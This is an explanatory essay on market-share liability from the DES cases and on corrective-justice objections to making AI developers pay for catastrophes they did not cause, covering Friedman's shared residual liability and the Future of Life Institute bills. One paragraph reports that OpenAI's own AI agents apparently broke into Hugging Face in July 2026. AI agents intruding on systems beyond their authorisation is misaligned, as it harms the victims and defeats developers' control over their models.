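# Corrective-justice objections to making AI developers pay for risks they did not cause

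## How market-share liability works and what corrective justice requires

Market-share liability is a rule of American tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when someone wrongfully injures them. The rule applies when a victim can show that one of several careless firms hurt her but cannot show which. Each firm then pays a fraction of her loss equal to its share of the market for the product. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would similarly charge developers for a catastrophe that another firm caused or that nobody can trace. Lawyers and philosophers had already raised many of the objections to such charges in debates over liability for a pregnancy drug.

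Doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell's mother took it while pregnant with her. Sindell later developed a malignant bladder tumour, which surgeons removed, and adenosis, a precancerous growth that needed constant monitoring. According to the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), about 200 companies had made DES, all from one formula. Sindell alleged that every maker had sold it without adequate tests or warnings. Her complaint also alleged that doctors customarily prescribed it by its generic name and that pharmacists dispensed whatever brand they had in stock. The cancer that DES causes in the daughters of women who took it takes at least ten or twelve years to appear. Sindell knew which drug had hurt her but not which company had made the pills her mother took.

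### What a claimant ordinarily has to prove

A claimant in negligence must show four things: the defendant owed her a duty to take reasonable care, it breached that duty, the breach in fact caused her injury (factual causation), and she suffered actual loss or damage. *Market Share Liability Adopted to Overcome Defendant Identification Requirement in DES Litigation*, a case note in the *Washington University Law Quarterly*, takes this list from a standard treatise. Some product claims do not require proof of carelessness, but even then a claimant must normally identify the firm whose product injured her.

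A claimant must prove that each part of her claim is more likely than not to be true (a probability above one half). If the evidence is evenly balanced, the defendant wins. Rostron's *Beyond Market Share Liability* (2004) calls this an "all or nothing" approach, because the claimant recovers her full loss if she meets the threshold and nothing if she falls just short.

Geistfeld explains in *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability* (2006) that the evidence against a company that sold 10 per cent of the DES on the market establishes a 10 per cent chance that it caused a given victim's injury, so it probably did not. If ten companies each held a tenth of the market, each could make this argument against every victim, and all ten would escape liability for injuries that they had certainly caused between them. But if a court accepted sales figures as sufficient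 proof, a company with 60 per cent of sales would owe the whole of every untraceable loss, including the 40 per cent of losses that its rivals' pills caused.

### From two hunters to two hundred drug makers

Sindell's lawyers relied mainly on *Summers v. Tice*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1948. Charles Summers was hunting quail with two companions, Tice and Simonson. Tice flushed a bird, which flew between Summers and the other two, and both men fired towards Summers from 75 yards away although they could see where he stood. One pellet lodged in his eye and another in his lip. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, and the pellet that caused it came from only one gun. Both men carried 12-gauge shotguns loaded with the same size of shot, so the trial judge could not tell which of them had fired it.

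On the ordinary standard, Summers would lose against both hunters, because a one-in-two chance that a given hunter caused the injury is not more likely than not. The Supreme Court of California unanimously shifted the burden of proof to the hunters, "each to absolve himself if he can", and a hunter who could not do so was liable for the whole loss. Both men had been negligent towards Summers, and if each could escape liability by blaming the other, the only innocent party would get nothing. Lawyers call this rule alternative liability, and most American courts have accepted it.

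The DES makers replied that Summers had sued everyone who could have shot him, whereas Sindell's appeal involved only five of the some 200 companies that could have made the drug her mother took. The Supreme Court of California agreed that this difference mattered. Judging by the number of companies alone, it was unlikely that any of the five had supplied the drug, and the company that had supplied it might well be absent from the case and pay nothing. The court therefore declined to apply the rule from the hunters' case unchanged.

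The court also rejected two other theories of liability. Sindell argued that the companies had acted in concert, but the court reasoned that copying one another's tests and sales methods was common in industry and did not amount to an agreement to sell a dangerous drug. She also argued for industry-wide liability, a theory from a case against six blasting-cap makers that formed nearly the whole American industry and had delegated some safety work to a trade association. The court thought the comparison failed because 200 firms had made the drug, they had not delegated safety work in this way, and a federal regulator set many of the standards.

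What it did in the end was change the way of measuring the chance. Sindell asserted that Eli Lilly and five or six other companies had made 90 per cent of the DES on the market. If she could prove that at trial and had those companies in court, the chance that the real culprit would escape fell to 10 per cent, however many small makers there had been. The rule that follows from this has three steps:

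1. The victim sues the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken. The court declined to fix a figure, though the law review article on which it drew had suggested 75 to 80 per cent.
2. The burden of proof passes to the companies. Any that can prove it could not have made the pills drops out, an escape known as exculpation. One defendant had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.
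3. Each remaining company pays the proportion of the judgment that matches its market share.

Naomi Sheiner wrote the article as a law student at Fordham, and the court borrowed her explanation of why the result was fair to the companies. Suppose that 1,000 daughters each suffer a loss of $100,000 and that one company sold a fifth of the drug. If every pill could be traced, that company would be the sole defendant in about 200 cases and would pay $100,000 in each, or $20 million. If no pill could be traced, it would be a defendant in all 1,000 cases and would pay $20,000 in each, which is also $20 million. The amounts are equal only across all the cases together. In any single case, the company either made the pills and pays too little, or did not make them and pays for harm it did not cause. The court conceded that even the totals would match only roughly, because nobody could reconstruct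 decades-old market shares exactly.

Four judges joined this ruling and three dissented. Justice Richardson, writing for the dissenters, objected that a company could now owe damages even when it was much more likely than not that it had played no part in the claimant's injury. That describes the rule correctly. No one had yet established that the companies were careless either, because the trial courts had dismissed the claims at the outset and the appeal decided only whether the claims could go forward.

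### How much each company owes

*Sindell* left open what happens when some makers are missing or bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect her entire judgment from any one defendant, who must then try to recover the excess from the others. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California unanimously adopted several liability in a ruling that covered at least 69 DES suits.

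Suppose a victim with a loss of $1 million sues companies that together hold 70 per cent of the market, and one of them holds 10 per cent. Joint and several liability would let her collect the full $1 million from that one company. Several liability limits its payment to $100,000, so she collects $700,000 in all and bears the other $300,000 herself. The Supreme Court of California reasoned that market shares were meant to keep each company's payments close to the harm its own pills had done, and that joint liability would defeat this purpose by making payment depend on who had the money. For the same reason, it refused to scale up the shares of the companies in court to cover the whole loss.

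*Brown* also left much of the ordinary claim in place. A drug maker was liable only if it had prepared the drug improperly or had failed to warn of dangers that it knew of or that science could have revealed at the time. Victims who relied on market shares could not sue for fraud, because fraud depends on what a particular company knew. The doctrine therefore relaxes the requirement to prove which careless firm caused the injury, but a claimant must still show fault. As Rostron points out, it also does not help a claimant who is seriously unsure whether the product made her ill at all.

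Risk-contribution liability is a broader version of market-share liability. It sets each defendant's share by how much risk it created, and market share is only one measure of that risk. Wisconsin adopted it for DES in 1984. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, a jury there could also consider whether a company had tested the drug, sought regulatory approval or issued warnings, and a victim who sued only one company could recover full damages from it.

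### How American courts divided

Other states did not all follow California. Geistfeld cites a 2005 draft of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, which found that no more than twenty jurisdictions had decided the question and that nine of those had rejected market-share liability. At most eleven were therefore in favour, and they did not all adopt the same rule. Washington presumed that the companies in court had equal shares unless they proved otherwise. New York, in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), used a national market and kept a company in the case even if it could show that its pills had never reached the claimant's mother. Illinois, Iowa and Missouri refused to adopt any version.

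The 2005 count is old, and the most recent survey, Reed Smith's *The Continuing Demise of Market Share Liability* (2026), goes through the states one by one without giving a total. It also comes from a law firm that plainly welcomes the decline it describes. The survey reports only one new decision in favour of claimants by a state's highest court since the firm's earlier survey in 2010, New Hampshire's 2015 ruling on a petrol additive. It also reports a firm rejection by the Texas Supreme Court in 2014, statutes in Georgia and Alabama that rule the doctrine out, and a Wisconsin statute written to overrule *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), which had extended risk-contribution liability beyond DES. Many of its other entries are weaker evidence of a retreat. For example, New York judges declined to apply the rule to corn syrup or robocalls but did not abandon it for DES.

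By 2004, Rostron could find reported decisions applying market-share liability to only five products other than DES, including a whooping-cough vaccine and asbestos brake pads. Courts had insisted that the product be fungible, meaning that one maker's version was interchangeable with another's. This requirement is partly justified because a company with a tenth of sales has a one-in-ten chance of having caused an injury only if every unit sold was equally dangerous, and most products vary from maker to maker.

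### Two ideas of justice

A disagreement about the purpose of damages underlies the disagreement about proof. Corrective justice is the principle that a person who wrongs another must repair the loss that the wrong caused that person. A driver who carelessly reverses through a neighbour's fence owes that neighbour the price of a fence, even if the neighbour is rich or someone else could pay more easily. Distributive justice is the fair sharing of benefits and burdens among members of a group, regardless of who caused them. When a storm takes the roof off a block of flats, nobody has wronged anybody, and the owners only have to decide how to divide the bill, perhaps by floor area or by income.

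Suppose that, unknown to everyone, Sindell's mother took pills from a company with a tenth of the market. Under corrective justice, that company owes Sindell her whole loss, not a tenth of it, and the other makers owe her nothing. Those makers may well have wronged other women, but then they must repay those women. Page (2019), in *Write This Down*, defends market-share liability but still counts compensation from the person who did the harm among the aims of tort law. If nobody can find that person, a judge who follows corrective justice strictly has to tell Sindell that she has a good claim but no one to bring it against. The hunting case is already awkward on this view because one of the two men was liable for a wound he did not inflict, although the man who did inflict it was at least in court.

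Under a distributive approach, someone has to bear the loss, and the question is who can most fairly bear it. The Supreme Court of California gave reasons of this kind in *Sindell*. It observed that manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost among their customers, while the same cost may ruin the injured person, and it saw no justification for making California's taxpayers pay. These reasons apply equally to a company whose pills Sindell's mother never took. They would also support helping a woman who has the same illness from an unrelated cause, though she gets nothing under market-share liability. Fair distribution can therefore justify charging all the manufacturers, but it does not by itself explain why only the victims of DES should receive the money.

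The court also argued, on grounds closer to corrective justice, that across all the cases each company pays for roughly the harm its own product did. Corrective-justice theorists and defenders of the rule disagree about whether a match between a company and a whole population of victims can satisfy a principle about one wrongdoer and one victim.

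## Four ways an AI developer could be made to pay for harm it did not cause

The DES makers had all sold the same drug, and any company with a sizeable share of the market had almost certainly injured somebody. Proposals to charge the developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) cover a wider range of situations. The paying firm might have caused the catastrophe, or it might certainly have had no part in it, or there might have been no catastrophe at all. An objection that succeeds in one of these situations may fail in another, so it helps to separate four charges:

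1. A share of an untraceable harm. Attackers use an AI model to write software that shuts down a city's water supply. Investigators establish that the attackers used a model but cannot tell which of five developers made it. Each of the five pays part of the loss.
2. A share of another firm's debt. Investigators trace the attack to one developer, and a court orders it to pay $50 billion. It has only $10 billion, so its four rivals pay the other $40 billion.
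3. Damages for unrealised risk. A developer releases a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, then withdraws it before anyone does so. The developer pays for having exposed people to the danger.
4. A levy. A statute requires every developer to pay a fixed sum for each unit of computing power it uses in training, before any model has hurt anyone.

| Charge | Who acted wrongly | Who was hurt | What links the payer to them |
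|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Untraceable harm | The unknown developer, and perhaps all five if all were careless | The city's residents | A chance that the payer's model was the one used |
| 2. Another firm's debt | The developer that the court held liable; its rivals may have been careful | The city's residents | The payer belongs to the same industry and creates similar risks |
| 3. Unrealised risk | The payer, if the risk was unreasonable | Nobody, though the payer put many people at risk | The payer's own model exposed them to danger |
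| 4. Levy | Possibly nobody | Nobody yet | Nothing connects the payer to any particular person |

Each charge lacks something that an ordinary negligence claim has. Under charge 1, there is a loss and a culprit, but nobody knows whether a given payer is the culprit. Under charge 2, the culprit is known, but someone else pays. Charge 3 falls on the firm that created the danger, but there is no injury to repair. One version of charge 3, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) attributes to the law professor Gabriel Weil, would increase punitive damages after a near miss to reflect the catastrophe that might have followed. Charge 4 is openly a tax on an activity.

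### Market shares and AI models

Proposals to apply the rule in *Sindell* to frontier AI are rare, if there are any. The most similar proposal is in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), which starts with an example of four companies. One supplies training data, another trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular purpose), and the fourth offers it to the public. A user then does harm with the model, and the victim struggles to prove how much each company contributed. The suggested remedy comes from the American law on cleaning up toxic waste sites, under which each contributor owes its share of the cost unless it can show otherwise.

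That resembles *Sindell* in dividing the loss and reversing the burden of proof. But all four companies worked on the model that caused the harm, and the only uncertainty is how much each contributed. In *Sindell*, most of the DES makers did not make the pills that any given claimant's mother took.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites *Sindell* as the best-known case of courts relaxing proof of causation when the ordinary rules would shut out a whole category of plausible claimants. It uses the case to show that judges can be flexible about evidence, and does not suggest dividing AI losses by market share.

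One likely reason for the lack of proposals is that AI models, unlike DES pills, are not interchangeable. If a chatbot with half of all subscribers refused every request for attack software and a model with few users complied, subscriber numbers would be a poor guide to which model the attackers used. Risk-contribution liability would fit better, because a court could look at what each model could do and how well its developer had guarded it. But the court would have to estimate the risk each model posed, which is much harder than adding up sales.

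### How often an AI catastrophe would be untraceable

Charge 1 matters only if investigators would often fail to identify the developer. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate how often they would fail, so any estimate has to be based on the ways a catastrophe might happen.

Harm is easiest to trace to a developer when the developer itself is running the model. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

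Tracing can also be fairly easy when outsiders use a model through an application programming interface (API). The model stays on the developer's computers, and the developer can log the requests customers send over the internet. If the police catch an attacker, the attacker's account should lead them to the model, but otherwise a victim may not know which developer's logs to ask for.

Harm is especially hard to trace to a particular model when the model is open-weight. The developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run the model on their own machines and the developer has no log of what they do with it. Ramakrishnan argues that victims of a cyberattack would often struggle to show that the attacker had used a particular open model, and that they would have a better chance if the developer had offered it only through an API.

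Ramakrishnan concludes that if victims must prove which model hurt them, a developer can reduce its liability by choosing a more dangerous way to release its model. Suppose a developer expects API access to lead to $1 billion of harm, 90% of it traceable, and open release to lead to $2 billion, 20% of it traceable. Open release doubles the harm but cuts the developer's expected bill from $900 million to $400 million. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) would do nothing to counter this incentive. Under negligence law, however, a court would be more likely to find a developer careless if it chose open release without a good reason.

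This is probably the best argument for charge 1. If developers had to pay shares of untraceable harms, they could no longer save money by making harms hard to trace. The charge might also fall mostly on the firms whose models make harms hard to trace. A developer that offered its model only through an API could search its logs for signs of the attack and, if it found none, try to prove that its model was not used. *Sindell* allowed defendants to avoid liability with this kind of proof. A developer of open weights would have no logs to search. The API developer's proof would be imperfect, since someone could have stolen a copy of its model, a danger Ramakrishnan also discusses.

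However, many AI harms described as hard to trace are not of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are difficult to connect to specific design choices and that responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. A victim may therefore know which model hurt her but be unable to show what its developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan gives a different example, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure in which the evidence leaves it unclear whether the attacker could have succeeded without the model, and so whether AI made any difference. Dividing the loss among developers by market share would solve neither problem, just as it never helped claimants who were unsure whether DES had made them ill.

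The strict DES problem arises only when a model clearly contributed to the harm, several developers' models could have done so, and investigators cannot tell which one did. That seems most likely when attackers run open-weight models on machines that nobody recovers. A catastrophe would also be investigated far more thoroughly than the harm in an ordinary lawsuit, so untraceable catastrophes may well be a minority. Their share would grow if more developers published the weights of their most capable models.

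### Friedman's shared residual liability

Even when investigators can trace a harm to a developer, the developer may not have the money to pay for most of it. The leading example of charge 2 addresses this problem. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should jointly cover the rest.

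He starts from three problems. The first is that AI firms are "judgment-proof", meaning they could not pay for the worst harms they might cause. He cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and suggests that someone could use an AI system to spread a worse virus. Because a firm can lose only what it owns, it has little financial reason to guard against harm that exceeds its assets. The second is that competition weakens the incentive further, since a firm that slows down to work on safety may fall behind rivals that do not. The third is that regulators move more slowly than the technology and know less about it than the companies do.

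The scheme would work in this order:

1. A court finds a developer liable for a catastrophe under whatever law already applies.
2. The developer pays until it has exhausted its ability to pay. Friedman calls this the exhaustion threshold.
3. The other frontier developers cover the remaining damages.
4. Each one's share is proportional to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from inputs such as computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI products.

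Suppose that $40 billion remains unpaid and that the four other developers have risk scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. They owe $16 billion, $12 billion, $8 billion and $4 billion. If the riskiest developer had halved its score to 2 beforehand, it would owe $10 billion and the other three would owe $6 billion more between them. Each developer therefore has a reason to lower its own score. It also has a reason to stop its rivals from causing catastrophes, because that is the only way to reduce the total they owe.

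Friedman took the structure from state insurance guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover an insolvent member's claims. The risk formula imitates the one that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects bank deposits, uses to set each bank's payments. He hopes that developers would respond by sharing safety technology, agreeing to outside audits and insuring one another, as many large American law firms do. Agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, so he suggests that the statute creating the scheme could include an exemption. He is proposing that a legislature enact the scheme, whereas judges created market-share liability.

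The objection he discusses at length is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear part of the cost. His main answer is the exhaustion threshold. Rivals pay nothing until the responsible firm has lost everything, so that firm still has strong reason to be careful. But he doubts that the threshold is always wise, because a failing developer might be close to an important safety advance, or a less scrupulous competitor might buy its staff and technology. So he also considers other triggers, such as a judgment above a fixed sum or above a percentage of what the responsible firm could pay, or a decision by a public authority. He adds that moral hazard already exists, because the public now bears whatever a bankrupt firm cannot pay. His scheme would move that cost to companies better placed to put pressure on a reckless rival.

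Friedman does not address the complaint that a careful developer would be paying for somebody else's wrong, either in the essay or in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter statement of the plan. His case rests on incentives and on getting money to victims. But one could draw three replies from the plan's design.

The risk formula does not measure danger well, which weakens the reply that each firm is paying for the danger it creates itself. Computing power, parameter count and revenue mostly measure size. Heavy spending on safety would not lower any of them, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. To support the reply, the formula would have to give credit for precautions, and a regulator would have to be able to check them.

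Another reply is that developers can watch one another, so a firm that pays has failed to restrain a rival. But the firm pays whether or not it tried. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports research finding that developers can usually prevent AI harms at the lowest cost, especially as models act with less human direction. That is a reason to charge the developer whose model did the harm. A rival cannot retrain or withdraw another firm's model, and firms have strong commercial reasons to keep competitors' staff out of their laboratories.

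The most promising reply is that the rivals' payments could be loans, which the responsible firm would repay over time. Friedman suggests this as a remedy for moral hazard. The wrongdoer would then eventually bear the whole loss, as corrective justice requires, and the careful firms would only have advanced the money. But the loans would be least likely to be repaid under the exhaustion threshold, when the responsible firm has nothing left. They would work better with an earlier trigger that kept the firm in business, but that would create more moral hazard.

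*Underwriting the Agent Economy* takes up the idea of spreading unpaid damages over the industry and adds that AI companies already share a kind of liability through their reputation. An AI disaster comparable to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would hurt all of them. This is plausible, but it shows only that careful firms would suffer from a rival's failure, not that they owe the victims anything.

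Friedman's proposal goes further than another that also uses the word "residual". Parisi (2023), in *Liability or No Liability?*, describes "manufacturer's residual liability" for robots, under which careless operators and victims answer for their own negligence and the manufacturer bears all the remaining accident losses, even if its robot had no defect. That manufacturer may have done nothing wrong, but its own robot was involved in the accident, whereas the firms that pay under Friedman's proposal need not have any connection with the accident.

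The scheme also depends on a court first finding a developer liable. Friedman leaves the rules for that finding to other law, and he accepts that if courts rarely held developers liable, their rivals would have little to fear. His proposal therefore does nothing for the victims of an untraceable attack, because no firm can be held liable and so there is no unpaid judgment to share. Charges 1 and 2 cover different cases, and a legislature that wanted to compensate victims in both would need both charges.

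### Who pays under the Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, has drafted two bills for American state legislatures. The bills would make it easier to sue AI developers, but they would not make a developer pay for a catastrophe that its work did not contribute to.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would impose strict liability when a frontier model causes at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Existing law treats some dangerous activities this way. As Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?*, a person who blasts with dynamite must pay for injuries from the rubble even after taking reasonable precautions.

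The bill would make every frontier developer in the "chain of development" jointly and severally liable. The chain includes the firm that trained the base model, any that substantially improved it and any that released its weights. The final split between them would depend on how much each had contributed to the harm. If a developer that had fine-tuned the model were bankrupt, the developer of the base model could end up paying the bankrupt firm's share. This resembles charge 2, but only among firms that helped to make the harmful model. The bill expressly exempts everyone outside the chain, so the rivals that Friedman would charge would owe nothing.

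Under the bill, victims would still have to prove that a particular model caused the harm. In its summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute complains that "victims can't prove what they can't see" because the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories. The bill responds by removing only the need to prove negligence or a defect. A special rule for open weights makes the developer liable for foreseeable catastrophes from any use or adaptation of them within five years of release, but even this helps only a victim who can identify the weights.

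The other draft, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would require more proof from the victim, who would have to show that the model was defective. It would also reach more defendants. Distributors and deployers could be liable as well as developers, but only to the extent that their own conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to count. A developer that blamed someone else's modifications would have to prove that they were responsible.

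This second bill would also require developers to keep records for six years, including logs of model behavior, which should make harms from API access easier to trace. If a developer failed to produce the records, a court could draw inferences against it on the factors relevant to whether its model was defective. The bill provides no similar inference that the developer's model caused the harm, which the victim of an attack with an unidentified open-weight model would need most.

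## The objection that liability must link one wrongdoer to one victim

None of the four charges requires proof that the developer caused the loss it is paying for. Some legal philosophers think such a payment cannot count as damages for a wrong, whatever a court or statute calls it. Ernest Weinrib, a law professor at the University of Toronto, develops this objection most fully in *Causal Uncertainty* (2016), which a Colombian law journal published in Spanish as *Incertidumbre causal* (2025). He asks what corrective justice allows when a victim cannot prove who or what caused her injury.

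### One wrong, one doer and one sufferer

When a claimant wins a lawsuit, the court takes money from the defendant and gives it to the claimant. The justification has to explain both why the defendant must pay and why the claimant should receive the money. Deterring carelessness explains only why the defendant should pay, and Sherwin points out in *Why Is Corrective Justice Just?* that fines could deter it just as well. The claimant's need for money explains only why she should receive it, and the state could provide it.

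Weinrib argues that a defendant must pay a plaintiff because he wronged her. That reason applies to both of them at once, since they are the doer and the sufferer of the same injustice. Legal theorists call this feature of private law correlativity.

Carelessness alone does not make someone a doer in this sense. A driver who speeds through an empty village has injured nobody. If he hits a pedestrian, causation links his driving to her injury. If another car hits her, he has still driven carelessly, but he did not injure her.

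Weinrib, citing Kant, treats private rights as the boundaries of a freedom that everyone has equally. This freedom protects the claimant's body and property from wrongful interference. It also lets the defendant act as he likes within the limits of other people's rights, and answer only for what someone has proved he did. A court may not take his money on a mere accusation, so the ordinary burden of proof protects his freedom much as the right to bodily safety protects hers.

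On this view, courts cannot make up for missing proof by matching a group of wrongdoers to a group of victims. Suppose that ten firms each carelessly injure 100 people, and nobody can tell which firm injured whom. Weinrib would object to charging each firm a tenth of the total, even though the firms together injured all 1,000 victims. He would say that there were 1,000 separate wrongs, and that each victim must show that the danger created by a particular firm turned into her own injury. Class actions do not change this, because they only let a court hear many individual claims together.

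Not everyone who accepts corrective justice agrees that liability must link one wrongdoer to one victim. Justice Rivlin of the Supreme Court of Israel proposed proportional liability for a defendant whose carelessness tends repeatedly to cause harm, when none of the claimants can prove causation individually. He thought this was consistent with corrective justice if the claims were considered together and not one at a time. Weinrib replies only that Rivlin's conception of corrective justice differs from his own. Sherwin similarly complains that Weinrib's earlier work shows that his theory is coherent but not why it should govern people's dealings with one another. The objection is therefore much stronger for someone who already agrees that damages exist to repair a wrong between two people.

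### Why both hunters can be liable

Weinrib defends holding both hunters liable, even though one of them did not hit the victim. He draws on *Cook v. Lewis*, a 1951 hunting case from the Supreme Court of Canada, in which the judges who favoured the victim disagreed about the rule. Justice Cartwright, for the majority, would make both hunters liable if both had fired carelessly in the victim's direction. Justice Rand would put the burden of proof on both hunters even if only one had endangered the victim. In Rand's view, the hunters had carelessly destroyed the victim's ability to prove who shot him, because they fired almost simultaneously.

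Weinrib rejects Rand's rule because it would require hunters to space out their shots in case someone later needed evidence for a lawsuit. It would also make a nurse who kept poor notes liable for a patient's death if only the notes could show whether a doctor's malpractice had caused it. But he thinks Rand was right to focus on the victim's lost chance of a remedy, and he uses that idea to support Cartwright's rule.

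He argues that the right to bodily safety survives its violation as a right to compensation from the wrongdoer. Both careless shots damaged this one right. The shot that hit the victim injured his body, and the shot that missed stopped him from finding out who owed him compensation. Nobody knows which hunter fired which shot, but each carelessly endangered the victim and damaged his right in one of these two ways.

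Weinrib allows this reasoning only under three conditions:

1. The claimant is the victim of a wrong. If one of the possible causes of the injury was innocent, the reasoning does not apply.
2. Each defendant acted carelessly towards this claimant.
3. The injury falls within the unreasonable danger that each defendant created for this claimant.

On Weinrib's view, the hunters' liability does not depend on the odds. Other writers had explained the case as a way of breaking a tie, because with two hunters the chance that each one hit the victim is exactly one half. On that explanation, three hunters would all go free, because each could show a two-in-three chance that he had missed. Weinrib thinks it would be strange for a victim to lose his remedy because more people had shot at him.

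This account stretches the idea of an injury. The hunter who missed is liable because his shot made the facts impossible to prove, and Weinrib concedes that the right to a remedy plays an unusual part here. To avoid making everyone who spoils evidence liable, he has to require that each defendant also endangered the claimant.

### Why the DES makers were a different case

According to Weinrib, the DES cases satisfied only two of his conditions. The daughters were victims of a wrong, and the companies that sold the drug for use in pregnancy had acted wrongfully. But DES in New York pharmacies posed no danger to a woman whose mother bought hers in California. Each company had wronged some of the daughters, but not every daughter who might sue it. (Strictly, this also means that a company may not have been careless towards the particular claimant, so a DES case can fail the second condition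 as well as the third.)

The Supreme Court of California had distinguished the hunters' case on another ground, that Sindell's appeal involved only a few of the many possible culprits. Weinrib does not think the number matters. Having every suspect in court may make it easier to show that nobody can identify the culprit, but corrective justice does not require them all to be there.

He gives an example in which the DES makers would be like the hunters. Suppose several companies supplied DES to a pharmacy, and a woman can prove that her mother bought the drug there but not which brand she bought. Every supplier endangered the pharmacy's customers, so the daughter should be able to recover her whole loss from any of them, just as Summers could from either hunter. Market-share liability would treat the pharmacy as a very small market and give her only a fraction of her loss from each company.

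Weinrib does not accept that courts can solve the problem by defining the market as narrowly as possible. In his example, the pharmacy is the reason the suppliers' conduct was careless towards this woman, whereas a market is whatever area and period a court can reconstruct from the surviving evidence. The same company might owe a large share in a case with good local records and a small share in a case with poor ones, which he compares to a lottery.

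Measuring market share nationally, as New York did in *Hymowitz*, would treat the companies more evenly. But each company would then pay for the danger it created for the public, not for an injury to a particular woman.

He concludes that a court leaves corrective justice for distributive justice when it moves from the hunters' rule to market shares, and he regards market-share liability as a distributive measure created by judges. Even if he is right about the kind of justice involved, it does not follow that the division was unfair to the companies or that the daughters should have received nothing.

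The distinction between a pharmacy and a market may be less sharp than the argument requires. A woman in a town with three pharmacies could have taken her prescription to any of them, so it seems arbitrary to say that only the suppliers of the one she chose endangered her. If the suppliers of all three endangered her, it is hard to say why the suppliers of all the pharmacies in a city would not. The contrast between New York and California is convincing because the two places are far apart, but many real cases would be less clear.

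Courts' reluctance to adopt market-share liability does not support this theory either. In *The Challenge to the Individual Causation Requirement in Mass Products Torts*, Gifford (2005) finds that the requirement to prove individual causation has been remarkably resilient, but he attributes this more to judges' concerns about the limits of their own role than to any acceptance of corrective justice.

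### When two people were equally careless

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson offered a different defence of the importance of causation in "Remarks on Causation and Liability" (1984). Fischer and Ennis set out her argument in *Causation and Liability* before criticising it. Thomson imagines a version of the hunters' case in which new evidence during the trial makes it practically certain that the pellet came from Tice's gun. The two men behaved equally badly and differ only in their luck, but Thomson still thinks that fairness requires Tice alone to pay.

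Thomson's argument has two parts. The first concerns a person, A, who injures himself freely and knowingly, for reasons of his own. A cannot make another person, B, pay for the injury, even if B was throwing bricks at him at the time. Thomson says B's freedom of action protects B from having to pay.

In the second part, A has an injury that B did not cause. A himself, a third person or a storm may have caused it. Whatever the cause, the facts about B are consistent with A having injured himself, in which case B would owe nothing. So nothing about B gives A a claim to B's money. If this is right, it protects Simonson after the new evidence appears, as well as any AI developer whose model played no part in a catastrophe.

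Fischer and Ennis doubt both parts of this objection. Suppose that A and B take turns playing Russian roulette on A's foot, and the gun happens to fire on A's turn. It is not obvious that B owes A nothing, because B had been doing the same thing.

The objection to the second part is more damaging. When A injures himself, B may owe nothing simply because nobody has to pay for injuries that other people inflict on themselves. That reason does not apply when a third person injures A. B's bad conduct, combined with the fact that A did not injure himself, might then be enough to require B to contribute. Thomson's conclusion would follow only if B's conduct had to be enough by itself to make B liable, and she gives no good reason to think it does.

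Freedom of action does not settle the matter either. Simonson pays nothing if people are free to do as they like unless they injure someone, but he could be made to contribute if that freedom ends when they expose someone to a significant danger. Fischer and Ennis argue that Thomson simply assumes the first view, and this seems right. Her example of the two hunters may still persuade people, but her argument does not show why they must accept it.

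However, Fischer and Ennis defend only a narrow alternative. They would divide the cost between the person who caused the harm, if he was careless, and anyone else who was equally careless towards the same victim and nearly caused the same kind of harm. They offer this only as an ideal of fairness. They accept that it would be impractical, because carelessness that injures nobody often leaves no trace.

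They also consider a version in which Simonson wakes up with a cold and stays home. He would have fired as carelessly as Tice if he had gone hunting, but they do not think he should pay, because he did nothing dangerous.

### Who is owed repair and who must provide it

According to Sherwin, a 1982 article by the American legal philosopher Jules Coleman separated three questions: why the victim should receive compensation, why a particular person should be liable, and how the compensation should reach the victim. His view at the time was that corrective justice required someone to make good a wrongful loss, but not necessarily the person who caused it. Lawsuits between wrongdoers and victims were only one way to do this.

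Under Coleman's original theory, compensating a bankrupt AI developer's victims with its rivals' money would be consistent with corrective justice. But he later decided that the theory was incomplete because it gave the wrongdoer no more reason than anyone else to repair the loss.

In *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), Coleman adopted what he called a mixed conception, in which the victim has a claim to have her wrongful loss repaired and the person responsible for the loss has the duty to repair it. He still thought that money from another source could discharge this duty, just as a third party can pay off a debt, so a public scheme like New Zealand's, which compensates accident victims, would not violate corrective justice.

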